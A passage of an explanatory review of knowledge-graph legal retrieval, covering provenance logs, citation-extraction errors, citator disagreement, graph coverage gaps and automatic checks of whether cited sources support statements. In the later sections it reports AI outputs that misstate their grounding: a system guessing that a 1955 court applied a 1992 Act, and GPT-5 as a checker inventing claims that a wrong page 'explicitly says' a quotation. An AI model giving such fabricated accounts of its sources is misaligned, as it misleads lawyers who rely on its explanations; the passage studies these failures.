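1. **Resolve the reference.** The model sends the words "Article 6, caput of the Brazilian Constitution" to a search function. ("Caput" is the term for an article's opening clause.) The function returns a ranked list of provisions, each with a confidence score and a permanent identifier, and the model picks one or asks the user what they meant.
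2. **Select the version in force.** The model sends the identifier and the date to another function, which returns the version that has been valid since February 2000.
3. **Fetch its ancestors.** A third function returns the parts of the constitution that contained the clause on that date, such as its chapter and title.
4. **Trace the amending act.** The version's record names the action that produced it. That action leads to the text that ordered the change and from there to Amendment 26 as a whole.
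5. **Fetch the text.** The model requests the official Portuguese wording, in which "a moradia" (housing) appears between work and leisure.
6. **Write the answer.** The model answers the question from the material it has collected.

De Martim's own plan for this question is shorter because the user asked only for the wording, so it goes straight from the version to the text. The functions for ancestors and amending acts are useful when the user also needs to know what the clause belongs to and why it changed.

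De Martim distinguishes recording that a program requested a particular version of a law from recording which amendment, ruling or other official act made that version law. A lawyer may need both, the search log to check what the program did and the amendment to show why the text had legal force in 2001.

### Where the model can go wrong

De Martim uses "probability isolation" to mean keeping the uncertain steps separate from the repeatable ones. The model can err at three stages: planning the search, finding the starting point (which de Martim calls anchoring) and writing the answer. The deterministic core runs between anchoring and writing. In the example, it selects the version and fetches that version's ancestors, the amending act and the text.

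A model can make a planning error simply by leaving out the date. The interface can reject a nonexistent date or an invented function, but the date is optional when selecting a version. Without one, the function uses the current date, so the program would return today's list of rights, including food and transport, without reporting an error. De Martim suggests that a future system could reject any plan that lacks a date it needs.

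Other plans fail because they leave out a step. The presumption-of-innocence clause in Brazil's constitution has had the same wording since 1988, but court rulings have repeatedly changed whether a defendant can be imprisoned after losing a first appeal. According to de Martim, a 1991 decision allowed it, a 2009 decision required a final judgment first, a 2016 decision allowed it again, and decisions in 2019 restored the 2009 rule. If the graph stores these rulings separately from the text and someone asks about the law in 2017, the calls that worked for Article 6 would return the right words but miss the 2016 ruling that determined what they meant.

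Anchoring errors occur when the model starts from the wrong provision. A user who mentions only "Article 6" could mean Article 6 of almost any law. The list of candidate provisions and their scores at least lets a reader see which ones the model chose and which it rejected.

The model can make writing errors even when the search works perfectly. It could leave housing out of the list, or describe a constitutional right to housing as a promise of a free home. The reader can check for these errors by comparing the answer with the text the program fetched.

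The model sometimes has to make a choice within the otherwise deterministic core. The function that selects a version returns a list, because a statute's text and an official interpretation of it can be valid at the same time. When the list has more than one entry, the function does not decide which one controls the answer, so the model has to choose.

De Martim limits the model to fixed functions because a model that writes its own database queries can make mistakes that are hard to notice. It might omit the condition that excludes repealed versions, and the query would still run and return a plausible result.

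*GraphRAGProv* (2026), by contrast, uses a language model to translate the question into a database query and returns the results as the answer, without having a model write any prose. It also records how-provenance, an account of which stored facts combined to produce each result. This design ensures that the answer depended on the source, provided that the source is the graph itself. But the model can make more mistakes in planning the search, because it writes the whole query. Turning the original documents into a graph can also introduce errors.

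The approach also works only when the graph contains enough to answer the question. *GraphRAGProv* cites an earlier system, KAG, that answered from the graph in 33%, 34% and 18% of cases on three sets of general questions. When its graph search found nothing, KAG searched the text as well. The approach would probably work less well for legal questions that call for an explanation than for requests for a date or a list.

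De Martim presents the SAT-Graph design as a specification without a benchmark, so nobody has measured how often a model using it would select the right version or identify the right amendment. De Martim proposes a test set that pairs questions with the correct sequence of calls as well as the correct answers, which would show whether a system had reached a correct answer through the wrong calls.

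De Martim also uses "trustworthy" in a narrow sense, to mean that people can inspect, reproduce and contest the evidence for an answer and trace it to objects in the graph. The word does not mean that the answer is legally correct. If the graph is missing an amendment, the deterministic functions can run exactly as intended and still return a misleading result.

### What a log could explain about "estoppel"

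The New Mexico work contains a small discrepancy that shows what a log is for. Barron and colleagues looked up the word "estoppel" in their graph and reported the results in two versions of their paper:

| | Earlier version | May 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes linked to "estoppel" | 131 | 136 |
| Topics with "estoppel" in their vocabulary | 341 | 328 |
| Nodes in the whole graph | 190,283 | 190,283 |
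| Edges in the whole graph | 16,927,700 | 16,927,700 |

Judging by the totals, the graph seems to have stayed the same, so the same query should have given the same results. The researchers may have changed the query. A broader query would normally find more statutes and topics, and a narrower one fewer of both. But the number of statutes rose while the number of topics fell, so one simple change to the query is unlikely to explain both.

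It is also possible that the graph did change and the researchers kept the old totals in the table, or that someone copied a number incorrectly. The diagram in the later version appears to contain a copying error. It gives 218 as the difference between its 853 cases and statutes and the 621 linked to the word in both ways, but the difference is 232. The diagram also gives 218 as the number of Supreme Court cases linked in both ways, so someone may have entered that figure twice.

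The exact query matters because the graph has two nodes for "estoppel", one as a topic keyword and one as an ordinary word. Of the 136 statutes in the later version, 68 are linked to both. The paper's description suggests that the other 68 merely mention the word. If so, a search from the keyword node would find 68 statutes and a search from the ordinary-word node would find 136. Both are reasonable counts of the statutes linked to "estoppel".

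A reader could find out what happened if the researchers had kept a log with four items:

| Item in the log | What a reader could check |
|---|---|
| Version of the graph | Whether the two searches used the same data |
| Full text of the query | Which node each search started from and what it counted |
| Date of the search | Which graph and software were in use at the time |
| Identifiers of the results | Which statutes appear in one result but not the other |

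A reader who had both graphs and both queries could run each query on each graph. If the earlier query returned 131 statutes on the earlier graph and 136 on the later one, the data had changed. If the earlier query returned 131 on both graphs and the later query returned 136 on both, the query had changed. If no combination returned 131, the published number was probably a mistake.

The list of results is useful even without a second search. A rise from 131 to 136 could mean that five statutes were new, or that ten were new and five had disappeared. A lawyer who had relied on the earlier list would need to know which statutes had appeared or disappeared.

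This kind of replay requires keeping old versions of the graph, or a record of every change to it. The SAT-Graph design handles this with two dates. The first specifies when the law was valid, and the second specifies which day's version of the database to search. Suppose an editor corrects an error in the graph in March. A reader who wants to reproduce a search from January can set the second date to January and should get the uncorrected result. Setting it to today should give the corrected one.

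### Locating an error

If the model can still go wrong while planning, anchoring and writing, a sceptic may ask what all this recording achieves. One benefit is that a reader who knows an answer is wrong can find out where the mistake happened. Suppose a system answers that Article 6 included a right to food on May 20, 2001, nine years before the amendment that added it. The log would let a reader distinguish four causes:

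- If the model picked a different provision from the list of candidates, the error was in anchoring.
- If the model requested a version without a date, or with the wrong one, the error was in planning.
- If the request was correct but the version that came back included food, the graph was wrong.
- If the fetched text did not include food but the answer did, the error was in writing.

Each cause needs a different repair. An editor can correct the graph for all later users, while a developer might prevent missing dates by making them compulsory. If a model had given the same wrong answer from memory, a lawyer could still correct it, but nobody would learn how to prevent the next mistake.

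De Martim describes this as moving errors to places where people can detect them more easily. That is useful, but it does not guarantee correct answers. The size of the benefit is unknown because nobody has timed lawyers looking for errors with and without such a log, or counted how many they find. One drawback of the design is that a system limited to fixed functions has to decline some questions that an ordinary text search would attempt.

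A detailed record can also make a wrong answer more convincing. De Martim warns that a result with the right structure but the wrong date may be riskier than an obviously incomplete one, because its precision encourages readers to trust it. The reader in the example already knew that food was added later. If the graph had the wrong starting date for that version, a reader without that knowledge would still find the right article, the right date in the request and an answer that matched the retrieved text word for word.

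## Whether the graph contains the right law

A wrong starting date is one of several faults in a graph that can lead to a well-documented but false answer. The graph can also join the wrong documents, lack a document altogether, or fail to record that a later court rejected a case. A trace exposes some of these faults more readily than others:

| Fault | Example | What a reader of the trace would see |
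|---|---|---|
| Wrong edge | A program misreads a number and links a malpractice opinion to section 41-5-3 instead of 41-5-13 | The opinion and the wrong section; opening the opinion exposes the mistake |
| Missing document | A court rule sets the deadline for an appeal, but the graph holds no court rules | Only the documents that the search found |
| Outdated version | Someone asks about section 12-1-7 in 2019 and gets the 2018 wording | The 2018 wording, recognisable as old only if it has a date |
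| Missing treatment | The graph holds *KRM v. Caviness* but no record that *Walker v. United States* withdrew its livestock sentence | A correct link to *KRM* and no warning |

### Errors in extracted citations

Programs that look for fixed patterns make few mistakes with citations in a standard form. Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Bundesrecht*, tested such a parser on 2,944 references to German law that people had labelled. For each part of a reference, such as the section or sentence number, the parser's output matched the labels at least 99.7% of the time. That figure overstates the parser's accuracy on the rarest part, the lettered item, because a reference without a letter counts as a match when the parser finds none. The set contains only 29 letters, and the parser found 79% of them. One of the three other parsers tested returned nothing for 22% of the references.

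A program that reads a citation correctly can still link it to the wrong text. The researchers checked 433 cited provisions against the government's official website and found that the program had returned the right text for 409, or 94.5%. It was right for all 98 whole sections but for only 75 of 90 single sentences, mostly because it miscounted sentences when one contained a list. In seven other cases it returned a larger provision than the one cited. The program reports the level it reached, so a reader can tell these cases from exact matches.

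About two thirds of the cross-references in the German graph by Siddig and colleagues point to a specific sentence, the level where Darji's program did worst. Siddig and colleagues used a different parser and report no error rate for these cross-references.

Missing edges are harder to measure than false ones. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026) describes a rule-based program that processed 100 million Ukrainian court decisions. In a sample of 200 decisions, all 1,903 extracted citations matched entries in a collection of known law. This rules out invented provisions, although a misread number could still match another real article. The only figure for missed citations comes from a second extraction, which found 791 of the 920 citations already stored (86%). Because this compares the program with itself, it cannot count citations missed both times.

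Language models can also list citations that the document does not contain. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek V3 divide Italian tax judgments into legal issues and list the authorities relevant to each. Two tax-law experts checked the results for 50 judgments. Of the 264 citations, 31 (11.7%) were false. Twenty of these were supposed "principles" of law, a vague category. Without that category, the error rate was 4.7%.

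The researchers then removed citations that a program could not find in the judgment. This filter removed 29 of the 31 false citations but also seven valid ones, leaving two errors among 228 citations. Both had a number and a year from the judgment but the wrong court.

The model was less reliable at choosing which authorities mattered. Agreement was measured by F1, which scores the overlap between two lists and is 100% when they are identical. The experts' lists scored 97.1% against each other, and the model's lists scored about 74% against the experts'. When the researchers ran the model again with the same settings, its two sets of unfiltered lists scored only 73.2% against each other. Someone who rebuilt such a graph from the same judgments would therefore get noticeably different edges, so an auditor needs the stored graph as well as the instructions for building it.

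Barron and colleagues report no error rate for the 289,102 citations that GPT-3.5 extracted from New Mexico law, and they name better extraction as future work. At the Italian rate of 4.7%, about 13,500 of those citations would be false, but the actual number could be much lower or higher because the model, language and task all differ. Even two missed citations could reverse the order of sections 41-5-1 and 41-5-13 in the system's list of authorities in malpractice appeals, where the first leads by 36 cases to 35. A filter like the Italian one would at least remove citations that appear nowhere in the opinions.

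### Why "cites" does not mean "relies on"

Even a perfectly extracted citation does not show why the court cited the case. *Walker* cites *KRM* partly to rely on it and partly to withdraw a sentence. An opinion may also cite a case because the losing side relied on it, or because a dissenting judge would have followed it.

Piccioli and colleagues measured how many of the citations in 31 judgments matter to the decision. They compared every citation a parser found with those that two experts considered relevant to the issues decided. One expert considered 57.8% of the parser's citations relevant, and the other, who had read a partly different set of judgments, considered 39.5% relevant. Many of the irrelevant citations came from the court's summary of the parties' arguments. Searching only the court's reasoning raised the shares to 81.3% and 53.6%, without losing any relevant citation that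 the full search had found.

A developer could make that improvement without a language model wherever judgments have clear headings. The New Mexico extraction covered whole opinions, so the graph treats a citation in a dissent like one in the holding. The published schema, which describes the types of node and edge, links constitutional clauses to documents that "reference or rely on" them, without distinguishing the two. It includes no edge type for overruling, limiting or correcting a case.

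The difference affects any search that uses citation counts to rank cases. If ten courts cite an old case to reject it, those citations will still move it up the list.

### What a record of treatment has to contain

Lawyers use "treatment" for what a later case does to an earlier one. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) sorts the labels that citators use into five groups. A later case can invalidate an earlier one, criticise or question it, limit or distinguish it, note that it conflicts with other authority, or cite it neutrally. A court distinguishes an earlier case when it finds that the facts of the two cases are too different for the earlier rule to apply. The earlier case remains good law for facts like its own.

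An edge labeled only "*Walker* overrules *KRM*" would wrongly discard the ruling on irrigation too. The edge has to link to the livestock sentence, and it needs a date so that a search for the law in 2000 does not apply a correction from 2007.

The graph also has to record whether the later court had the power to overrule the earlier cases. A program could have read the Court of Appeals opinion on unavoidable accident correctly and still wrongly marked the Supreme Court's older cases as overruled, because only the Supreme Court could overrule them.

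Some opinions report that another court has overruled a case. In Demir and Canbaz's data, the label for these reports occurs 18 times, and the label "overruled" only six. A program that confuses the two will record the wrong court and date for the overruling. A legislature can also replace a judge-made rule without naming any case, which leaves no citation to extract.

### How well specialists and models classify treatment

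Citator publishers employ legal editors to keep these records, and the editors often disagree. Paul Hellyer compared three American citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, in a 2018 article that Kristina Niedringhaus reviewed for the online journal Jotwell. Hellyer collected 357 pairs of cases in which at least one citator listed the later case as treating the earlier one negatively. All three listed negative treatment in only 53 pairs, so they differed on about 85% of the 357. They matched on the kind of negative treatment in only about 11% of all the pairs.

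Disagreement does not show which citator is wrong, so Hellyer also read the opinions. Shepard's and KeyCite had missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds. Some errors were serious. Every citator mislabelled at least one of the four cases in the sample that the United States Supreme Court had later overruled, and one mislabelled three. Hellyer also found that such mistakes could spread to the entries for other cases.

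The sample overstates how often the citators disagree overall, because it leaves out pairs that all three citators treated as neutral. It also leaves out any negative treatment that all three missed. The products may have changed since 2018, but the study is still good evidence that a trained editor's label can be wrong.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave language models an easier version of the task. They used 236 pairs from the United States Supreme Court in which a majority had explicitly overruled an earlier case. Each model received the full text of the later opinion. In one test it had to name every case that the opinion overruled, and in another it had to say whether the opinion overruled a particular case. These are the percentages of correct answers for the two best models:

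| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name every overruled case | 73.3 | 71.2 |
| The same, opinions from 1954–2025 | 74.7 | 82.5 |
| The same, opinions from 1882–1953 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| The same, opinions from 1810–1881 | 64.7 | 35.3 |
| Confirm that a particular case was overruled | 42.4 | 75.4 |

The oldest group has only 17 pairs, but GPT-5's decline is steep enough to concern anyone whose collection includes old cases. One common error was giving an incomplete answer. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two earlier decisions, but one model named only the second. In a graph built from that answer, the first would still appear to be good law.

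The two models failed differently on the last test. Gemini answered "unknown" for 131 pairs, while GPT-5 did so for three and wrongly answered "false" for 55. Gemini's errors are easier to repair when building a graph, because a program can send every "unknown" to an editor, whereas a wrong "false" leaves out the edge without flagging it for review.

Every opinion in this test overruled an earlier decision, so the results cannot show how often a model would wrongly report an overruling in an ordinary opinion that overrules nothing. A graph builder has to process thousands of those ordinary opinions.

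Demir and Canbaz tested models on a wider range of treatments, using 239 of the pairs that Hellyer had labelled. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the five broad groups, with 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini scored highest on the detailed labels, with 67.7%. Always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored about 65% on the broad groups, because 156 of the 239 pairs are in that group. Gemini recognised only 70% of the 30 invalidations, the group where a mistake does most harm. Demir and Canbaz had also made the task easier by excluding ambiguous pairs and giving the models only the paragraphs that discussed the earlier case. Newer models may do better on both tests, but a developer would have to measure that before relying on their labels.

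Even a good record of how later courts treated a case helps only if the search uses it. Westlaw has its own citator, KeyCite. Yet Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's AI product attributed a panel's ruling about interest on pooled trust accounts to a federal appeal court, although the full court had overruled the panel.

### Outdated wording

Statutes raise a simpler problem, because a new version replaces the old one on a known date. A graph can record that date, but many do not. The New Mexico schema records a year for each case but only a citation for each statute. A reader who traced an answer to section 12-1-7 could see the wording the system used, but could not tell from the schema's fields whether that wording dated from 2018 or 2019.

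Current wording can also be wrong if the question is about the past. The collection by Darji and colleagues holds only the text in force when they downloaded it, so their program links a citation in an old judgment to that version. Their accuracy figure of 94.5% does not measure this fault, because they left out provisions that the legislature had since repealed or renumbered. The test by Siddig and colleagues compares the addresses of provisions, not their wording, so a search would get credit for finding the subsection a court cited even if the legislature had rewritten it since the judgment.

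De Martim's design avoids both problems by storing every version with its dates, but its results are "conditional on the correctness and completeness of the underlying graph state". A program can check that each version begins when the previous one ends, but it cannot detect an amendment that nobody entered, because the old version still appears to be in force. The only way to find that gap is to compare the graph with a list of amendments from another source.

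### What the search could not find

A careful reader can question wrong edges and outdated wording because they appear in the trace, but a law missing from the graph leaves no sign there. The trace records what the system used, and even a log that includes failed searches shows only that the graph had no match, so "No authority found" is only as reliable as the graph's coverage.

Siddig and colleagues found that their graph covers 90.3% of the provisions cited in their set of decisions by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The other 9.7% are outside its scope or impossible to retrieve. The graph holds 58 codes, while the official collection used by Darji and colleagues has 6,873 federal laws and regulations. Less than 1% of the laws account for about nine tenths of the citations because courts repeatedly cite a few major codes. Coverage would be far lower for questions about obscure regulations.

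The figure is also biased in the graph's favour because the researchers chose the codes according to which ones courts cited in the larger collection that includes these decisions. It is weak evidence about tax or social-security disputes, which go to other German courts.

A graph that lacks only a small share of cited provisions can still be incomplete for many decisions. If each provision had an independent 90.3% chance of being in the graph, the graph would contain every cited provision for only 60% of decisions that cite five (0.903⁵). The real share is likely to be higher, because missing provisions probably cluster in the same few laws.

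The retrieval scores do not reflect these gaps because Siddig and colleagues counted only citations to codes in the graph. That is reasonable for comparing search methods, but a lawyer needs the missing provision just as much as the ones in the graph.

The New Mexico system has gaps in certain types of law. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that it only partly integrates administrative codes and court rules, although opinions cite both. Agencies use administrative codes to set out the detailed requirements that a statute leaves open. A system without them could correctly report what the sick-leave statute says and still miss a regulation about how to apply it. The collection also has no opinions from the United States Supreme Court, whose rulings on the federal Constitution bind New Mexico's courts. One of the collection's topics is unlawful searches under the Fourth Amendment, where a federal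 decision could undermine a line of state cases without any change to the graph.

The same reasoning applies when the graph shows no negative treatment for a case. According to *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 opinions in a collection are no longer good law, and that the graph contains 90% of the later decisions that matter and labels 70% of those correctly. It will then flag about 50 of the 80 opinions (80 × 0.9 × 0.7), leaving about 30 among the 950 without a warning. The check cuts the risk that an opinion is bad law from 8% to about 3%, which is useful, but the absence of a warning doesn't prove that an opinion is still good law.

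The public-defender project decided against searching case law alone for this reason. It searches past briefs and internal documents instead, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases. The project describes detecting overturned cases automatically as an unsolved research problem.

To measure omissions, a tester needs a list of the relevant law that does not come from the graph. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should cover both the authorities a system cited and those it omitted. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) offers one way to do this, with 413 questions on American law for which experts supplied the answers and verified authorities. A system that misses the controlling case will often fail to match the expert's answer, even if all its citations are genuine.

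### Checking the graph against official sources

Defenders of graph retrieval have a good reply to much of this, which is that anyone can check and correct a graph built from legislation. The graph has a stated list of contents and an official identifier for each provision, so a reader can compare its text with the official publication. A language model's memory can't be checked or corrected this way, and a correct answer about one section is little evidence that the model will be right about the next.

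The German check of 433 provisions shows that this works in practice. It found 24 errors, and the researchers could trace each to a cause, such as a miscounted sentence or a flattened list. But they compared the program's output with the same official website that had supplied its text, so an error on the website would appear in both. The stronger test is to compare the graph with the official gazette, where a government publishes each new law, because this would also reveal missing amendments.

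This reply partly extends to case law. An auditor can check that an opinion exists, that the stored text matches the court's copy, and that every extracted citation appears in that text. New Mexico's numbering also helps auditors find missing opinions. If a collection has the Court of Appeals opinions numbered 102 and 104 for 1996 but not 103, an auditor can look for the missing one.

An auditor can only partly check treatment in this way. The *Constitution Annotated* has a public list of explicit overrulings by the United States Supreme Court, which Zhang and colleagues used as their answer key. The list includes a case only if a majority of the court said it was overruling that case, so it leaves out cases that the court only limited or discredited. For those, an auditor has to read the later opinions and decide how much of the earlier one still holds, and Hellyer's comparison suggests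 that another competent reader may well decide differently.

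## Whether the cited source supports the statement

Even if a graph contains the right opinion, complete and up to date, a system can cite it for something the judges never decided. To catch this, someone has to compare the statement with the linked text.

### Existence, relevance and sufficiency

A source supports a statement when its text, read in context, justifies the statement. Suppose an answer cites section 50-17-3 for the statement that New Mexico employers must let staff use all the sick leave they accrue. The section exists and covers sick leave, but it doesn't support the statement, because an employer can limit use to 64 hours in twelve months.

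It is easiest to check whether a cited case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. The tool can't determine whether a real case supports the point made, so Hicks recommends "a careful read of the cited case".

A supported statement may also not be enough to establish the conclusion a reader wants to draw. Section 50-17-3 supports the claim that employees earn at least one hour of leave for every thirty hours they work. To conclude that a particular worker has earned ten hours, a lawyer also needs to know how long the worker has been employed and whether the employer granted the year's leave in advance.

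Even specialists have to agree on what counts as support. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), four legal experts independently labelled three pilot decisions in human-rights cases, then met to resolve their disagreements and define more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion. In the main evaluation, an expert separately judged whether the selected passages were enough to conclude that a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

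### Counting supported statements

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Take an imaginary answer about the New Mexico water dispute:

| Statement | Citation | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The water rights did not pass automatically with the land. | *KRM v. Caviness* | Yes |
| KRM therefore owned the water. | *KRM v. Caviness* | No |
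| The Supreme Court later withdrew a remark about livestock. | *Walker v. United States* | Yes |
| The Court of Appeals sent a question back to the trial court. | None | No |

Two of the three citations support their statements, so precision is 67%. Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. The last statement is true, but it lowers recall because it has no citation.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested whether the citations in early AI search engines' answers supported the sentences they were attached to. About three quarters of the citations did, and about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations.

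Later studies use similar names for different measures. *AQuAECHR* (Weidinger, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) measures "citation faithfulness", which leaves out statements without a citation. The imaginary answer would score 67%, and a system could improve its score by citing sources only for its safest statements. *GRACE* (2026), on Canadian statutes, reports "section recall", the share of the sections in a reference answer that the system also cites, so a system could score 100% while misdescribing every section.

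### The answer about *Smith v. South*

The New Mexico system's answer about *Smith v. South* shows how little support a relevant source can give. Lottie Smith and Bryan South divorced in Washington State in 1945, and the court there ordered South to pay $30 a month for their daughter. After both parents had moved to New Mexico, Smith sued for $870 in missed payments. In June 1949 they agreed that Smith would give up the overdue money, and that South would have custody during the school year and pay $25 a month in the summer. A New Mexico court approved the agreement the same day. In 1954 Smith asked the court to set it aside and enforce the Washington decree.

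Barron and colleagues asked their system what legal issues the case raised about enforcing the decree, and how the court dealt with the conflict between the decree and the later agreement. The answer has eight sentences, which can be compared with the opinion by Compton:

| Sentence in the answer, paraphrased | What the opinion contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The issue was whether to enforce the decree or consider the changes the parents had reportedly agreed. | Smith did ask the court to enforce the decree. On appeal she challenged the trial court's power to approve the agreement and the validity of its order. | Partly supported |
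| 2. The parents claimed to have changed the payments informally. | Both parents signed the agreement, and a court approved it. | Contradicted |
| 3. The court considered principles for enforcing child support across state lines. | Compton discussed jurisdiction and the respect that one state owes another's judgments. | Supported, but vague |
| 4. The court emphasised formal judicial process. | Writing the agreement into the order would have been "better practice", but the order was valid without it. | Unsupported |
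| 5. The court likely examined whether any court had approved the changes, and whether they complied with the Uniform Interstate Family Support Act. | The approval is a stated fact. The Act did not exist. | Impossible |
| 6. That Act provides ways to set, enforce and change support orders across state lines. | Nothing about the Act. | Unsupported |
| 7. Without court approval, the Washington decree would remain enforceable. | A court had approved the agreement, so this question did not arise. | Unsupported |
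| 8. The court would protect the child's interests and respect Washington's authority unless a court had properly changed the order. | The child's welfare controls custody, and Washington's decree does not settle custody for all time. | Partly supported |

*The Uniform Interstate Family Support Act (UIFSA) 2008* (Fish, 2011) dates the Act in the fifth sentence to 1992, and the Uniform Law Commission's *Act Archive* files the drafting documents under the same year. The court therefore could not have applied it in 1955. *Commone sense in child support enforcement* (McCabe) explains that an older uniform act had connected the states' support systems since the 1950s, but Compton's opinion does not mention that act either.

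The opinion fully supports one of the eight sentences and partly supports two others. The fifth sentence includes the disclaimer that the Act "wasn't explicitly mentioned in the text snippet". Evidently the model had only part of the opinion and guessed the rest. Words like "likely" and "would" are a useful sign of such guessing, because a decided case already has an outcome to report.

The answer also leaves out what the court decided. Compton upheld the order approving the agreement because Smith had brought the New Mexico lawsuit herself and had agreed to be bound by the result. The justices then sent the case back because the trial judge had not decided whether South had missed payments under the 1949 order. Barron and colleagues describe the case in their reference list as "Remanded with instructions" on the default issues, so the outcome was available in their paper.

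Part of the question had no clear answer. Justice McGhee, dissenting in part, asked whether the Washington decree would come back into force if South had defaulted on the agreement, and complained that the majority had left such questions open. A good answer would have reported this uncertainty.

### Why matching words are not enough

*Smith v. South* also contains sentences that a reader could quote accurately and still misuse. Compton quoted a legal commentary on how courts generally treat support orders based on an agreement. According to the commentary, courts can punish a parent for contempt if the parent disobeys such an order. Someone could cite the passage as a New Mexico ruling on contempt, and its wording would match the claim almost exactly. But nobody had asked the court to hold South in contempt, so the passage is not a holding on that point.

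The facts of a case can also limit its holding. Smith could not challenge the New Mexico court's jurisdiction because she had asked that court for help. The case therefore gives much weaker support to a claim about a parent who was brought to court against her will.

Whether a statute supports a statement may depend on words in a section other than the one cited. If an act defines "family member" to include a domestic partner, a sentence about leave to care for family members covers domestic partners without mentioning them. An exception elsewhere in the act can also narrow the cited section, making an accurate quotation misleading.

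*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that relied on section 1023 of a code without naming section 1023/1, which contains a good-faith exception. One examiner gave the answer 1 point because it omitted "the decisive provision". Two others gave it 7 and 8, and one of them considered the exception implicit in the reasoning. Three language models gave it between 5.5 and 6. Their scores were close to the middle of the examiners' range, but no examiner gave a similar score, so averaging would hide the disagreement over whether the answer had to name the exception.

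Lawyers also cite sources for reasons other than direct support. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) worked with legal analysts to distinguish citations that directly support a statement from those that record a case's history or provide background, comparison or contrary authority. About 70% of the citations in two collections of American opinions and briefs offered direct support. A checker that treats the rest as failed support will wrongly report them as errors.

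### What automatic checkers compute

Lawyers can't read every source behind every answer, so developers use programs to look for unsupported statements. The simplest program searches the source for the quoted words. *GRACE* sorts quotations into exact matches, traceable quotations with formatting changes or gaps, and untraceable ones. This check catches invented quotations, but the contempt passage from *Smith v. South* would pass.

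An entailment model estimates the probability that a statement follows from a source text. Barron and colleagues used one in their 60-question test, along with two related measures, SummaC and FactCC.

SummaC compares sentences in pairs. In its simplest form, it finds the source sentence that best supports each sentence in the answer, then averages the results:

score = (1/*n*) × Σ<sub>*j*</sub> max<sub>*i*</sub> *E*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>j</sub>*)

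Here *n* is the number of sentences in the answer, and *E* is the estimated probability that source sentence *s<sub>i</sub>* entails answer sentence *a<sub>j</sub>*. Suppose the answer is one sentence, "Employees can use the leave they carry over." One source sentence allows unused leave to carry over and scores 0.8. The next lets the employer cap the use of that leave and scores 0.1. SummaC uses only the highest score, so the answer gets 0.8 despite the cap. This is a serious weakness because legal drafters often put a rule and its exception in separate sentences.

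FactCC is a model trained on examples labelled as consistent or inconsistent with a source. Many of the inconsistent examples were correct sentences that had been altered, for instance by changing a name or a number. FactCC is therefore better suited to finding a wrong date than to finding a dictum presented as a holding.

The New Mexico test compared answers with reference texts, so a high score could not show that a source cited in an answer supported that answer.

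A graph can also serve as a checker. Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, extract one graph from the source and the question and another from the answer, then compare them. Entity grounding (*EG*) is the share of names, dates and other items in the answer that also appear in the source or question. Relation preservation (*RP*) is the share of relations in the answer that match relations there. The combined score is roughly:

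score = 0.7 × *EG* + 0.3 × *RP*

If a lease requires the tenant to pay the landlord and the answer says the landlord must pay the tenant, every name is present but the relation is wrong. *EG* is 1 and *RP* is 0, so the answer scores 0.7. A developer would have to set the passing score above 0.7 to catch the error.

Noël and colleagues tested the method on 550 questions about court opinions and 550 about leases. They measured the probability that a correct answer would score higher than a false one, where chance is 50%. On the opinions, their method reached 84% and an entailment model 69%. On the leases, the figures were 94% and 92%. However, the researchers made the false answers by swapping names and adding contradictions, and *EG* works by comparing names.

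They also call an answer "provably grounded" if its whole graph fits inside the source's graph. This doesn't prove that the source supports the answer, because the source's graph may omit important qualifications. For example, Smith alleged that she had made the agreement because of fraud, while the trial judge found that both parents had acted in good faith. If a program recorded the fraud but not that it was only alleged, an answer that stated the fraud as fact could get a perfect score.

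### Language models as checkers

A language model is the most flexible checker because it can process the statement and the source together and output an explanation with its verdict. Chen and colleagues' Auditor works similarly.

Verma tested 14 model configurations on about 2,750 citations from American court opinions and briefs. Some citations were left as their writers had made them. In others, Verma substituted an unrelated case or changed only the page number, so that the citation led to another part of the same opinion. The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases but far fewer of the wrong pages. These are the percentages for four configurations:

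| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Valid citations flagged, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Valid citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 34.9 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 82.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 11.0 | 82.7 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 54.0 | 5.4 |

Suppose an opinion has 100 citations, ten of them to the wrong page. At GPT-5.4's rates, the checker would catch six of the ten but also flag about 12 valid citations, so only a third of its warnings would be right. With stricter instructions to check the cited page, it would catch about seven errors but flag about 18 valid citations.

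The models often accepted a page because it was on the right topic. In one example, the correct citation for a quotation about reading statements in context was page 364 of an opinion. Verma changed it to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the changed citation and incorrectly wrote that the page "explicitly says" something close to the quotation. It gave invented explanations of this kind for about two thirds of the errors it missed. A lawyer who read only the explanation would probably have been reassured.

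Detecting many of these errors doesn't require a language model. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the citation included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. A program could search the page for the quoted words first and leave only the harder judgements to the model.

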